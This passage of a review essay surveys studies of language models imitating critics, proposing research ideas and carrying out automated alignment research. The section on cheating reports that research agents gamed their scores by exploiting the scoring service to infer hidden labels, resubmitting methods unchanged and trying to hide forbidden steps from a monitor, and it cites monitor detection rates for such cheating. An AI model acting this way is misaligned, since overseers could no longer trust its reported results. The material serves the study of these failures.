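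Imitation thus seems to work best when the question is close to something the person has already written or said. Papers on the same topic helped GPT-5.1 more than papers on earlier topics, and interviews predicted people's attitudes better than their behaviour in games. This fits Wentworth's objection that a predicted future post must go well beyond the training data to be useful. Models therefore seem to imitate a researcher least well when a user asks for something new, such as a new containment idea.

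### Predicting a critic's objections

Gwern's simulated comments avoid much of this difficulty. Critics often repeat their objections, so a model can find them in the critic's published work. An objection can be useful if it is new to the draft's author, even if it is familiar in the field. The author can often check whether it applies. For example, if a simulated security researcher objects that a containment proposal relies on a human reading every message the system sends, the author can work out how many messages there will be, whether or not the real researcher would have raised the point. However, a simulated objection is not evidence of the critic's opinion, and an author who quotes it as such misrepresents a real person.

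Whether the critic's name adds anything to a plain request for criticism is an open question, but one that an experimenter could answer by comparing predicted comments with real ones. The experimenter would collect posts on which a particular critic commented after the model's training data ended, so that the model can't have memorised the comments. For each post, the model would write the same number of objections under several conditions:

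- a plain request for criticism
- the critic's name
- the name and the critic's earlier comments
- the name and earlier comments of a different critic

The last condition follows the experiment by Gu and colleagues. It separates knowledge of this critic from the general benefit of seeing how people on the forum argue. Before scoring, someone should rewrite all the objections, real and predicted, in the same plain style. Otherwise the judges may respond to a familiar tone, as the experts on Dennett could. Judges who don't know which condition produced an objection would then decide which predictions match a real one. Two measures summarise the result:

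$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{real objections that the model predicted}}{\text{all real objections}}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{predictions that match a real objection}}{\text{all predictions}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critic made 200 objections, and that a model predicts 35% of them from a plain request and 45% when it is also given the critic's own earlier comments. If a different critic's comments raise the figure to 43%, eight of the ten points gained come from having examples of good criticism rather than from imitating this critic. The sample is also rather small. If the objections are independent, a ten-point difference is only about two standard errors, and a two-point difference could easily be chance.

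Low precision would be harder to interpret, because a prediction without a match may still be something the critic believes. Critics don't write down every objection, and they choose which posts to comment on. The experimenter could ask the critic to mark unmatched predictions as "I would say this" or "I wouldn't", much as the commenter on "MIRI as a Service" suggested. Separate reviewers should judge whether each objection is valid, since a plain request might produce fewer matches but more valid objections.

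## Expert reviews of AI research proposals, before and after they are carried out

Researchers have mostly asked experts to judge the quality of models' research ideas, because a new idea can't be checked against an original the way a simulated critic's objections can be checked against the real critic's. The main studies of this kind test whether models can produce good ideas at all. They don't compare a model given a researcher's persona with the same model without it.

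### Ideas judged on paper

The first large comparison is now mostly of historical interest, because it tested a model from 2024. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to write one proposal each. Every proposal had to describe a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics that included safety, bias and coding. For each one, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a proposal on the same topic. The agent retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the 200 or so that remained.

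A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and in a small test experts could no longer tell the AI proposals from the human ones. Seventy-nine researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing their source. On average, the AI proposals scored higher than the human ones for novelty (5.64 against 4.84), slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but the last two differences could easily be due to chance.

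The comparison probably favored the agent. It could choose its best from about 200 distinct ideas per topic, while most of the human researchers thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the researchers ranked that idea only in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When half of them sorted ideas into the top and bottom quarters, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

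Some reviewers noticed weaknesses in the AI ideas from the proposals alone. They found the ideas vague about implementation, or thought they relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as that a model can accurately flag its own hallucinations. The human ideas were usually more modest. One reviewer wrote of one, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work."

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

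To find out which ideas worked, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 experts to carry them out. The experts named the topics they preferred and then received an idea at random, without being told where it came from. Twenty-four got an AI idea and 19 a human one. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

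| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Overall scores fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the human ones. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final differences are not statistically significant. Neither group scored well, since a 4 means rejection at a major conference and a 6 is just above the acceptance threshold.

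Luck in the first round of reviews may explain part of the fall. The 24 AI ideas averaged 5.38 in that round, compared with 4.83 for the agent's 49 top-ranked ideas, so some of the 24 probably had generous reviewers. But even if that whole difference was luck, the AI ideas would still have lost about 1.4 points, roughly twice as much as the human ideas. Careless work is an unlikely explanation, because reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same for staying faithful to the original idea.

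The most important flaw was that many methods didn't work very well. Reviewers who saw only the written ideas had often scored them on the assumption that the experiments would succeed. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did little better than a simple prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers who saw results also examined the experimental setup much more closely, and raised problems that reviewers of the written ideas had almost entirely overlooked. They objected that one project used different measures from other work on its problem, that another compared its method only with the weakest alternatives, and that a third needed too much computation.

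The experts found other flaws when they tried to follow the plans. One AI proposal called for a dataset that doesn't exist, and another for two datasets that lacked the social information its experiment needed. A third included a comparison that is impossible to run on a commercial model without access to its internals. Six AI ideas relied on large studies with native speakers or other human judges. The experts replaced these studies with automatic scoring to save time and money, though the planned human study had been a major reason for one idea's high excitement score. Leaving out those six ideas hardly changed the result.

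Reviewers' scores for the proposals also poorly predicted which projects would do best. The correlation between overall scores before and after the projects were carried out was -0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. There were too few projects to rule out a moderate correlation, but a strong one would probably have shown up. A persona that makes a proposal sound more expert could therefore raise the proposal's score without making the project more likely to succeed.

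### Six projects on safety

Safety was one of the smaller topics. The first study had five safety ideas from each source, and the experts in the second carried out four AI ideas and two human ones. Si and colleagues give final overall scores for three of these projects, which they picked at random as examples:

- "Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation", an AI idea for making models more robust through defence strategies they generate themselves, scored 4.8.
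- "Adaptive Semantic Masking", an AI idea for a prompting method that defends models against attacks, scored 4.5.
- A human idea for making a model behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge scored 5.3.

Both AI projects scored well above the average of 3.41 for AI ideas, but two projects can't show that models are better at safety than at other topics. Nor could the full set of six settle whether AI or human safety ideas are better. In the first study, the scores of individual ideas had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points. If the safety projects vary as much, the standard error of the difference between four AI ideas and two human ones is

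$$1.25\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{2}}\approx1.1$$

The two groups would then have to differ by more than two points before anyone could rule out chance with much confidence.

The human project also shows how narrow the topic was. It used four copies of a model: one to decide whether a question touched on a forbidden subject, one to answer ordinary questions, one to deflect forbidden ones, and one to check every reply. On multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 26.3%, while accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%. But the model still had the forbidden knowledge. The system answered forbidden multiple-choice questions by picking one of the four options at random, so a score near 25% shows that it recognised the questions.

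All the ideas in both studies were for prompting methods that one person could test in three months. For most of them, an experiment could show whether the method beat the alternatives. Most containment proposals have no comparable test, so flaws like these might never be found.

### Agent designs and expert preferences

Si and colleagues' agent was one of many designs. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models working alone with five agent designs, each run on both DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-4o. Every system received the titles and abstracts of the same earlier papers and had to propose a new method. Between them, 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 comparisons, each time choosing the better of two anonymous proposals. Chen and colleagues turned these choices into chess-style ratings, in which a higher number means that a system wins more often.

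| System | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model alone | 1,100 | 830 |
| AI-Researcher | 1,277 | 972 |
| Virtual Scientists | 930 | 843 |
| ResearchAgent | 911 | 839 |
| SciMON | 872 | 728 |
| MOOSE-Chem | 821 | 675 |

AI-Researcher, which develops several possible directions, selects one and writes it up in a structured form, improved both models. Its 177-point lead over DeepSeek V3.2 alone means that experts would be expected to prefer its proposal in

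$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-177/400}}\approx73\%$$

of comparisons. The other four designs made DeepSeek V3.2 worse. They include Virtual Scientists, the team of debating roles also known as VirSci. Experts would be expected to prefer its proposals to those of DeepSeek V3.2 alone only 27% of the time. With GPT-4o the team did slightly better than the model alone, but the 13-point difference is negligible.

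A better model helped at least as much as the best system design. GPT-5.1 on its own had the highest rating, 1,294, and used less than a quarter as many tokens as AI-Researcher with DeepSeek V3.2. ResearchAgent used more tokens than any other system but was rated lower than the model it was built on, so extra computation alone doesn't explain AI-Researcher's success.

The ranking is somewhat unfair to the agents. Chen and colleagues switched off the agents' literature searches and removed their outside sources of knowledge so that every system would have the same information. Those features are central to several designs. MOOSE-Chem, for instance, lost its collection of chemistry papers. A full version of Virtual Scientists might do better than the one they tested.

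Presentation also affected the choices. When two systems had similar ratings, experts preferred the longer proposal 56% of the time. Highly rated proposals contained formulas, algorithms and detailed plans for experiments, while the lowest-rated ones often read like abstracts. Detail helps anyone carrying out an idea, but it doesn't show that the idea works, and nobody carried out these proposals. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes a blind study of 26 pairs, each with an idea that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the final text rated the untested rewrite higher in ten pairs.

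### Proposals compared with the following year's papers

A different approach is to check whether models propose what researchers go on to do. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The agents searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with 11,566 papers that appeared in the same fields between January and August 2026. The study used six models, most of them small or inexpensive rather than the strongest of 2026.

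Zhong and colleagues used two measures of how closely the proposals matched real papers. The first compares reference lists. If a proposal and a paper each cite 20 works and have five in common, they cite 35 different works between them, so their overlap is 5/35, or 14%. They found the closest paper for each proposal and the closest proposal for each paper, averaged the overlaps in each direction, and combined the two averages into one score. To score well, proposals have to resemble real papers and cover the whole field, so a thousand proposals that all resembled the same paper would do badly.

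The second measure compares ideas. A language model summarises each document under five headings: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For every 2026 paper, another model checks whether any of the five most similar proposals agrees with it on each heading. Agreement on a heading where human papers seldom agree, such as the research plan, counts for more. In a check on 40 pairs of summaries, the model's decisions matched those of the majority of three human annotators 70% to 88% of the time, depending on the heading.

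Human papers also score only 11% to 14% for ideas when compared with the other papers in their field. Zhong and colleagues use such scores as the human level. On average, the AI proposals reached about 26% of the human level for citations and 18% for ideas. These figures came from comparing 300 proposals at a time with thousands of papers. When the researchers generated as many proposals as there were papers, the scores rose only a little and levelled off far below the human level, so the smaller number of proposals seems to explain little of the shortfall.

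The agents' proposals matched human papers more often on the problem than on the research plan. In automated research, proposals by Llama 4 Scout with no assigned topic matched the problem of 7% of human papers but the plan of only 0.4%. Human papers matched one another's problems 19% of the time and plans 3% of the time. In one example from machine learning systems, a human paper and two AI proposals dealt with the delay when a model has to load parts of itself from slower memory. The human paper and one of the proposals trained the model to reuse parts it had already loaded. The other proposal left the model unchanged and predicted which parts it would need next, so that they could be loaded early. That proposal counts as a miss, though its approach isn't obviously a bad idea.

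### One role and many similar proposals

Zhong and colleagues also varied what they told the agents. In the FREE condition, each agent is told only that it is an independent researcher in the field and how the field is defined. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a bare expert persona. In TOPIC, each agent also gets a research topic. In LANDSCAPE, agents get no assigned topic but see a list of the most common tasks and methods in the field's 2025 papers. In FRONTIER, agents get a topic and can read proposals other agents wrote in an earlier round.

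For each condition, the researchers measured idea diversity by how much of a proposal had no counterpart among the most similar proposals in the same set. A score of 100% would mean that no proposal shared anything with its neighbours. These are the results for automated research:

| What the agent received | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Researcher role only (FREE) | 12.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
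| Role and list of common work (LANDSCAPE) | 9.9% | 22.5% | 22.3% |
| Role and topic (TOPIC) | 62.2% | 55.8% | 59.1% |
| Role, topic and peers' proposals (FRONTIER) | 63.3% | 73.6% | 63.8% |

The human papers scored 87.5%. Agents given only the role kept returning to the same few subjects. In the 1,136 proposals DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote this way, three subjects made up 63% of the task labels: testing AI agents, verifying scientific claims and the safety of AI scientists. The three most common subjects in the human papers made up 23%.

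Assigning different topics more than doubled the diversity for each of these models, and raised it almost fivefold for Gemini. Giving every agent the same list of a hundred common tasks and a hundred common methods had very little effect, perhaps because the agents were drawn to the same entries. As in the experiment by Deng and colleagues, different starting points helped, though here they were topics instead of personas. Someone who wants fifty different containment ideas could therefore assign fifty specific problems.

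The instructions in all four conditions begin by giving the model the role of a research scientist, so the results don't show whether that role caused the repetition. Without it, the proposals might have been just as repetitive, or more so. Greater diversity didn't bring the proposals much closer to human research. Across the twelve settings in the table, the match with the ideas in human papers stayed between 1.7% and 2.7%, compared with 10.5% for the human papers themselves.

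### Proposals that match no human paper

One objection is that this way of scoring penalises originality, since a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of in 2026 would match nothing. Zhong and colleagues accept that matching doesn't measure merit. They set out to measure research taste, which they define as agreement with the choices a research community actually makes, including weak papers as well as strong ones.

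In their results, Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, yet expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest. Chen and colleagues also compared similarity with ratings in Ideation Arena, where each task came from the reference list of a real paper. Systems whose proposals were closer to that paper were not rated higher for quality (correlation of -0.04) or novelty (-0.08).

Zhong and colleagues ran a blind review to find out whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities. Eleven experienced reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026, with two reviews per document. Half the proposals shared at least their problem with a human paper, and the other half had no counterpart. The table shows how many points lower the AI proposals scored than the corresponding papers on a scale from 0 to 100.

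| Measure | All proposals | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Presentation | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Contribution | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Soundness | 11 | 9 | 13 |
| Feasibility | 12 | 8 | 15 |
| Expected success | 20 | 15 | 26 |
| Overall rating | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The AI proposals trailed least in presentation and most in expected success. The unmatched proposals did worst on expected success, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that they were mostly weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. They also checked whether these proposals repeated older work, and found that in automated research, proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash overlapped less with the earlier literature than the human papers did. But they don't take this as a sign of originality, because human papers often continue a group's previous project.

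The review only partly supports their conclusion. Matched and unmatched proposals both scored 11 points below the human papers in the overall rating, so reviewers didn't consider the unmatched ones worse in every respect. The blinding was also imperfect. Reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers as AI-generated, and they may have marked down work they attributed to AI. They also read each document's abstract. A finished paper's abstract usually reports that its method worked, which a proposal can't do, and this alone could have raised the papers' scores for expected success.

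Expected success is a forecast, and Si and colleagues found that such forecasts had a correlation with actual results of only 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. Individual reviews could also be harsh on finished research. One reviewer gave a 2026 paper that tests whether AI agents secretly sabotage the research they submit 0 for soundness and 20 for expected success, and guessed that an AI had written it. In another case, a reviewer gave a proposal that Gemini wrote with only the researcher role the same overall rating as the human paper it was matched with, and higher scores for soundness and expected success.

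Averages also give little information about rare, excellent ideas. If one unmatched proposal in a hundred were a real missed opportunity, a sample of 48, the number in this review, would contain none about 62% of the time ($0.99^{48}\approx0.62$). If it did contain one, the proposal's two reviewers would still have to recognise it from an abstract and a summary.

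## Safety research that AI agents carried out and tested

An AI agent that can run its own experiments can test its ideas, so nobody has to judge from an abstract whether they would work. In two 2026 studies, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators gave agents alignment problems on which performance could be scored. The agents proposed methods, trained models with them and measured the results. The researchers call these agents automated alignment researchers (AARs). Neither study compared agents given a researcher's persona with the same agents without one, so both are mainly evidence about whether a model can do safety research at all.

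### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for the people. The weak model labels examples, getting some wrong, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Ideally, the stronger model learns the task without learning the weak model's mistakes.

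In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{student's accuracy with correct labels}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

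In a hypothetical case, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 70% when trained on the teacher's labels, it has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. In the invented example, those scores would correspond to accuracies of about 65% and 79%. The agents worked in separate computing environments but shared findings on a forum and could reuse each other's code. Together they worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

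The figure of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions on the test set as often as they liked and got a score each time. They never saw the correct labels, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that these scores guided the search, so the test set was not held out.

As a stricter test, the researchers applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding data that had not been used to develop them. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was still twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It depended heavily on the student's own guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

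### One discovered method in plain steps

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78 on the chat task, works out which of the teacher's labels to distrust:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
2. For each example, note how confident the teacher was, how steady the student's leaning was and whether the two agreed.
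3. Use these clues to estimate how often the teacher mislabels examples of that kind.
4. Combine the teacher's label with the student's leaning to get a probability that the first reply is better.
5. Train the student on these probabilities, then use its improved predictions to estimate them again. Do this twice.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the student puts the chance that reply A is better at 70%, but the teacher chose B. Suppose also that on examples like this, the teacher chooses B 60% of the time when B is better and 30% of the time when A is better. The new probability that A is better is

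$$\frac{0.7\times0.3}{0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.6}\approx54\%$$

The student therefore learns that the example is nearly a toss-up, whereas ordinary training would have taught it that B is better.

In one of the simpler methods, the student first trained on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a slower rate. This method scored 0.68, almost three times the human result. Wen and colleagues found some of the methods surprising but could understand them, and checking the ideas took them far less time than coming up with them would have.

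The method that scored 0.78 did not clearly improve a production model. On Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, it raised the held-out score by half a point, which was within the noise. The base model only weakly preferred one reply over another, so the method's first step gave little information for correcting the labels. Wen and colleagues tried only the simplest way of asking for the model's preference, and they suspect that a better way might have worked.

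### Ten failures with public tests

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covered ten problems instead of one, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For each problem, it used an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

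Four agents first surveyed the literature on the failure. Then five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same loop:

1. Read the survey and the results so far, search the web and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper that explains the method, before there are any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, which rejects methods that use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
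4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and post the result for the other agents.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closed, and they took the geometric mean of these fractions:

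$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b},\qquad S=(c_1\times c_2\times\dots\times c_n)^{1/n}$$

A method that closes 40%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 20%, below the ordinary average of 28%. If it leaves even one benchmark unimproved, it scores zero. The agents therefore had to reduce the failure in several settings at once.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. In all ten cases, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

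Using several benchmarks proved essential. When one team developed methods using a single test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model is processing), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt injection test and −12% on a third, where it left the model worse than before.

The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one model plays out invented scenarios with the target model and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The agents' methods did better than no training on almost every failure. The score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception, even though the deception method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well on Petri as the winner, so the later part of the search may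 have improved the benchmark score without making the model more honest in new situations.

The winning methods also reduced general ability somewhat. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in mathematics, academic knowledge or following instructions, but the samples were so small that a drop of about 10 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

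### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much more capable model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten failures together without making any of them significantly worse.

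In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained around 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets, and training on it closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

This is a much better result on a production-scale model than the one in April, but the evidence is of a different kind, because the 65% is a Petri score and the agent also used Petri scores to guide its search. Anthropic's full training has to address many problems besides these ten, so the comparison doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace it. The researchers also didn't test whether the agents' improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

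### Comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The research team then implemented the ideas and trained the target model three times for each one. The ideas covered seven of the failures.

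The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Anthropic reports that on deception, the best method from each of several agent runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while the average idea from six researchers closed 20%. The agents' best method did about 20% better than the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't see results and revise their ideas. That is a serious disadvantage under the scoring, which gives zero to an idea that helps on two benchmarks and leaves a third unchanged. An agent that sees the zero can fix the problem in its next attempt. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

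The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each failure, compared with four or five human ideas. Suppose that agents and humans had exactly the same spread of scores and luck decided the order. The agents would still have the best method on all seven failures with a probability of about

$$\left(\frac{150}{154.3}\right)^7\approx82\%$$

Winning on all seven is therefore weak evidence that an agent's typical idea is better than a researcher's, but much better evidence that agents can try and improve far more ideas in the time available. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues add that their participants may not have been the strongest in the field, and that researchers at leading laboratories might have had more time and resources to develop better ideas.

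On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were similar. Both used the model's own answers as examples to train it to answer the same way under pressure as it does when asked plainly. The human proposal focused on questions where the model had given in to pressure. The agent added pairs of passages that were identical except for a planted statement, which was true in one and false in the other. For example, one passage might say that Australia's capital is Canberra and the other that it is Sydney. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it couldn't score well by contradicting everything.

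### Familiar methods and forced novelty

Most of the agents' methods were variations on published work. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a known approach. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The agents switched approaches when another worked better. On jailbreaks, for example, they moved from imitating good answers to preference optimisation partway through.

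Chen and colleagues tested the effect of requiring novelty in two further runs, on sycophancy and power seeking. An agent could train a model only if an LLM judge with web access considered the method surprising enough. The judges scored novelty from 1 to 100, where 21 to 40 means an obvious combination or a close variant of published work.

| Novelty score of the best method | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
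|---|---:|---:|
| Human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Agents, no novelty requirement | 39 | 42 |
| Agents, novelty requirement | 64 | 66 |

By this measure, the agents' usual methods were about as novel as the human ones. With the novelty requirement, the agents did better on the sycophancy benchmarks than without it, and equally well on the power-seeking benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, but the novel method for sycophancy was less safe than the usual one and barely better than no training.

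The agents could move away from the standard approach when they had to, and this sometimes helped. But two runs are too few to show how often it would, and the judge's score didn't predict which of the new methods would work outside the benchmarks. A novelty score from a language model is only an estimate, even when the model searches for earlier work.

### Cheating and other ways to raise a score

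An agent that tries to raise a score may do so without solving the problem. In April, the agents picked out lucky runs, found patterns in the data that revealed answers, and used the scoring service to work out some of the hidden labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries.

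In August, another model read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed any that looked suspicious. The researchers excluded 39 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents built training data that resembled the tests or tried to hide a forbidden step from the monitor. The study did not report any of the excluded attempts as a success.

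The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor caught. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well models find cheating in records of this kind. They collected 169 records of AI research that contained cheating. Another model had inserted most of the cheating into honest work. A typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found an average of 73% of the cheating commands in a record, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 55%. Finding the exact command is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so these figures don't show how much cheating the August monitor missed, but they suggest that it probably missed some.

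Scores can also rise through behaviour that breaks no rule. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues had agents reduce ten kinds of harm together. The best method they accepted scored 21.6. They rejected another that scored 48.0 because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. Of the 73 methods rejected in that run, 69 failed the check for such refusals. Without that check, the researchers would have chosen a model that scored more than twice as high but was less useful.

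### What the agents were told

Neither study reports giving its agents an instruction like "you are a veteran alignment researcher". The August briefing consists of a definition of the failure, an explanation of the score, a list of benchmarks with the model's current results, a note that a hidden benchmark exists, and the rules. The phrase "experienced alignment researcher" appears only in the extra instructions for some runs, where it describes the person whose idea the agent should develop. The agents that surveyed the literature had the title "librarian", but each also had a specific subject to cover.

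In April, the agents received tools, working code for earlier methods and suggested starting points. One agent's suggestion was to use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internals, and another's was to give some examples more weight than others. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes the researchers as calling these directions "very ambiguous and short".

Giving each agent a different direction made a large difference in April. Nine agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human baseline, well short of the 0.97 that nine agents with directions achieved. To measure diversity, the researchers sorted the ideas into eleven families of methods and calculated the entropy

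$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. If all the agents work on one family, the entropy is 0 bits. If they divide evenly among eight, it is 3 bits. Entropy fell quickly without assigned directions and stayed higher with them. As in the studies by Deng and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues, different starting points prevented repetition, and here they also led to a better result.

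More detailed guidance did not help. In early trials, agents did worse with a fixed sequence of steps than when they chose their own, because choosing let them run a quick test of an assumption before committing to a full experiment. The researchers also had Claude write a large set of specific ideas in advance. Those ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled did not work. Debate among models reduced the clustering but didn't remove it. These trials were informal, but they are evidence against the usual way of using a persona, in which a model writes a finished proposal without testing any part of it.

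In Chen and colleagues' August results, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. On jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas instead of a single shared one raised the starting entropy from 1.5 bits to 1.9, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods and the final scores were no better. Across the ten main runs, diversity stayed flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising.

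Several differences could explain this. The April directions were vague and left the agents to find a method, while each August direction was a complete method. The August agents also began with a literature survey, and many of these failures already had a published approach that worked well, so agreeing on it early may have done little harm. In April, the published methods had scored poorly. Chen and colleagues didn't test short, vague directions, so the two results don't contradict each other.

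Anthropic has released the code for both systems, so other researchers could use them to test a researcher's persona. They would need many runs with the persona and many without, because one of each would show very little. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from one run, the score fell from 23% to 17%, but repeated runs of the same set-up varied by more than that.

### Where human direction still helped

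In both of Anthropic's studies, people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success. Li and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied that earlier step in October 2026 by asking an agent built on Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for AI research agents. A good benchmark had to be difficult for current models and pass a review by a language model, which checked, among other things, whether the tasks were valid and solvable.

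The researchers varied how much direction a person gave the agent. With no direction, the agent chose its own subject. In one benchmark, models had to judge whether a scientific paper's authors had answered a reviewer's criticism. The table shows four models' scores on the resulting tests, where a lower score means a harder benchmark.

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
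|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90.0 | 84.0 | 80.0 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Giving the agent a single sentence about what to build made little difference to the benchmark's difficulty for three of the four models, while detailed direction made it much harder for all four. Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 were not used to develop the benchmark, so the added difficulty did not come only from weaknesses specific to the models the agent used during development. Detailed direction also helped more than a single sentence on a second benchmark, which tested whether models avoid proposing research ideas that have already failed, but Claude Opus 5 still scored 84.4.

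Human advice also helped when the agent got stuck. After five rounds on a third benchmark, about faulty training code, Muse Spark still scored above 92. The researchers then split the run into two versions. In one, a person told the agent to set longer tasks, use complete code files and check whether the repaired code behaved correctly. Muse Spark's score fell to 64.2 with this advice and to 88.1 without it.

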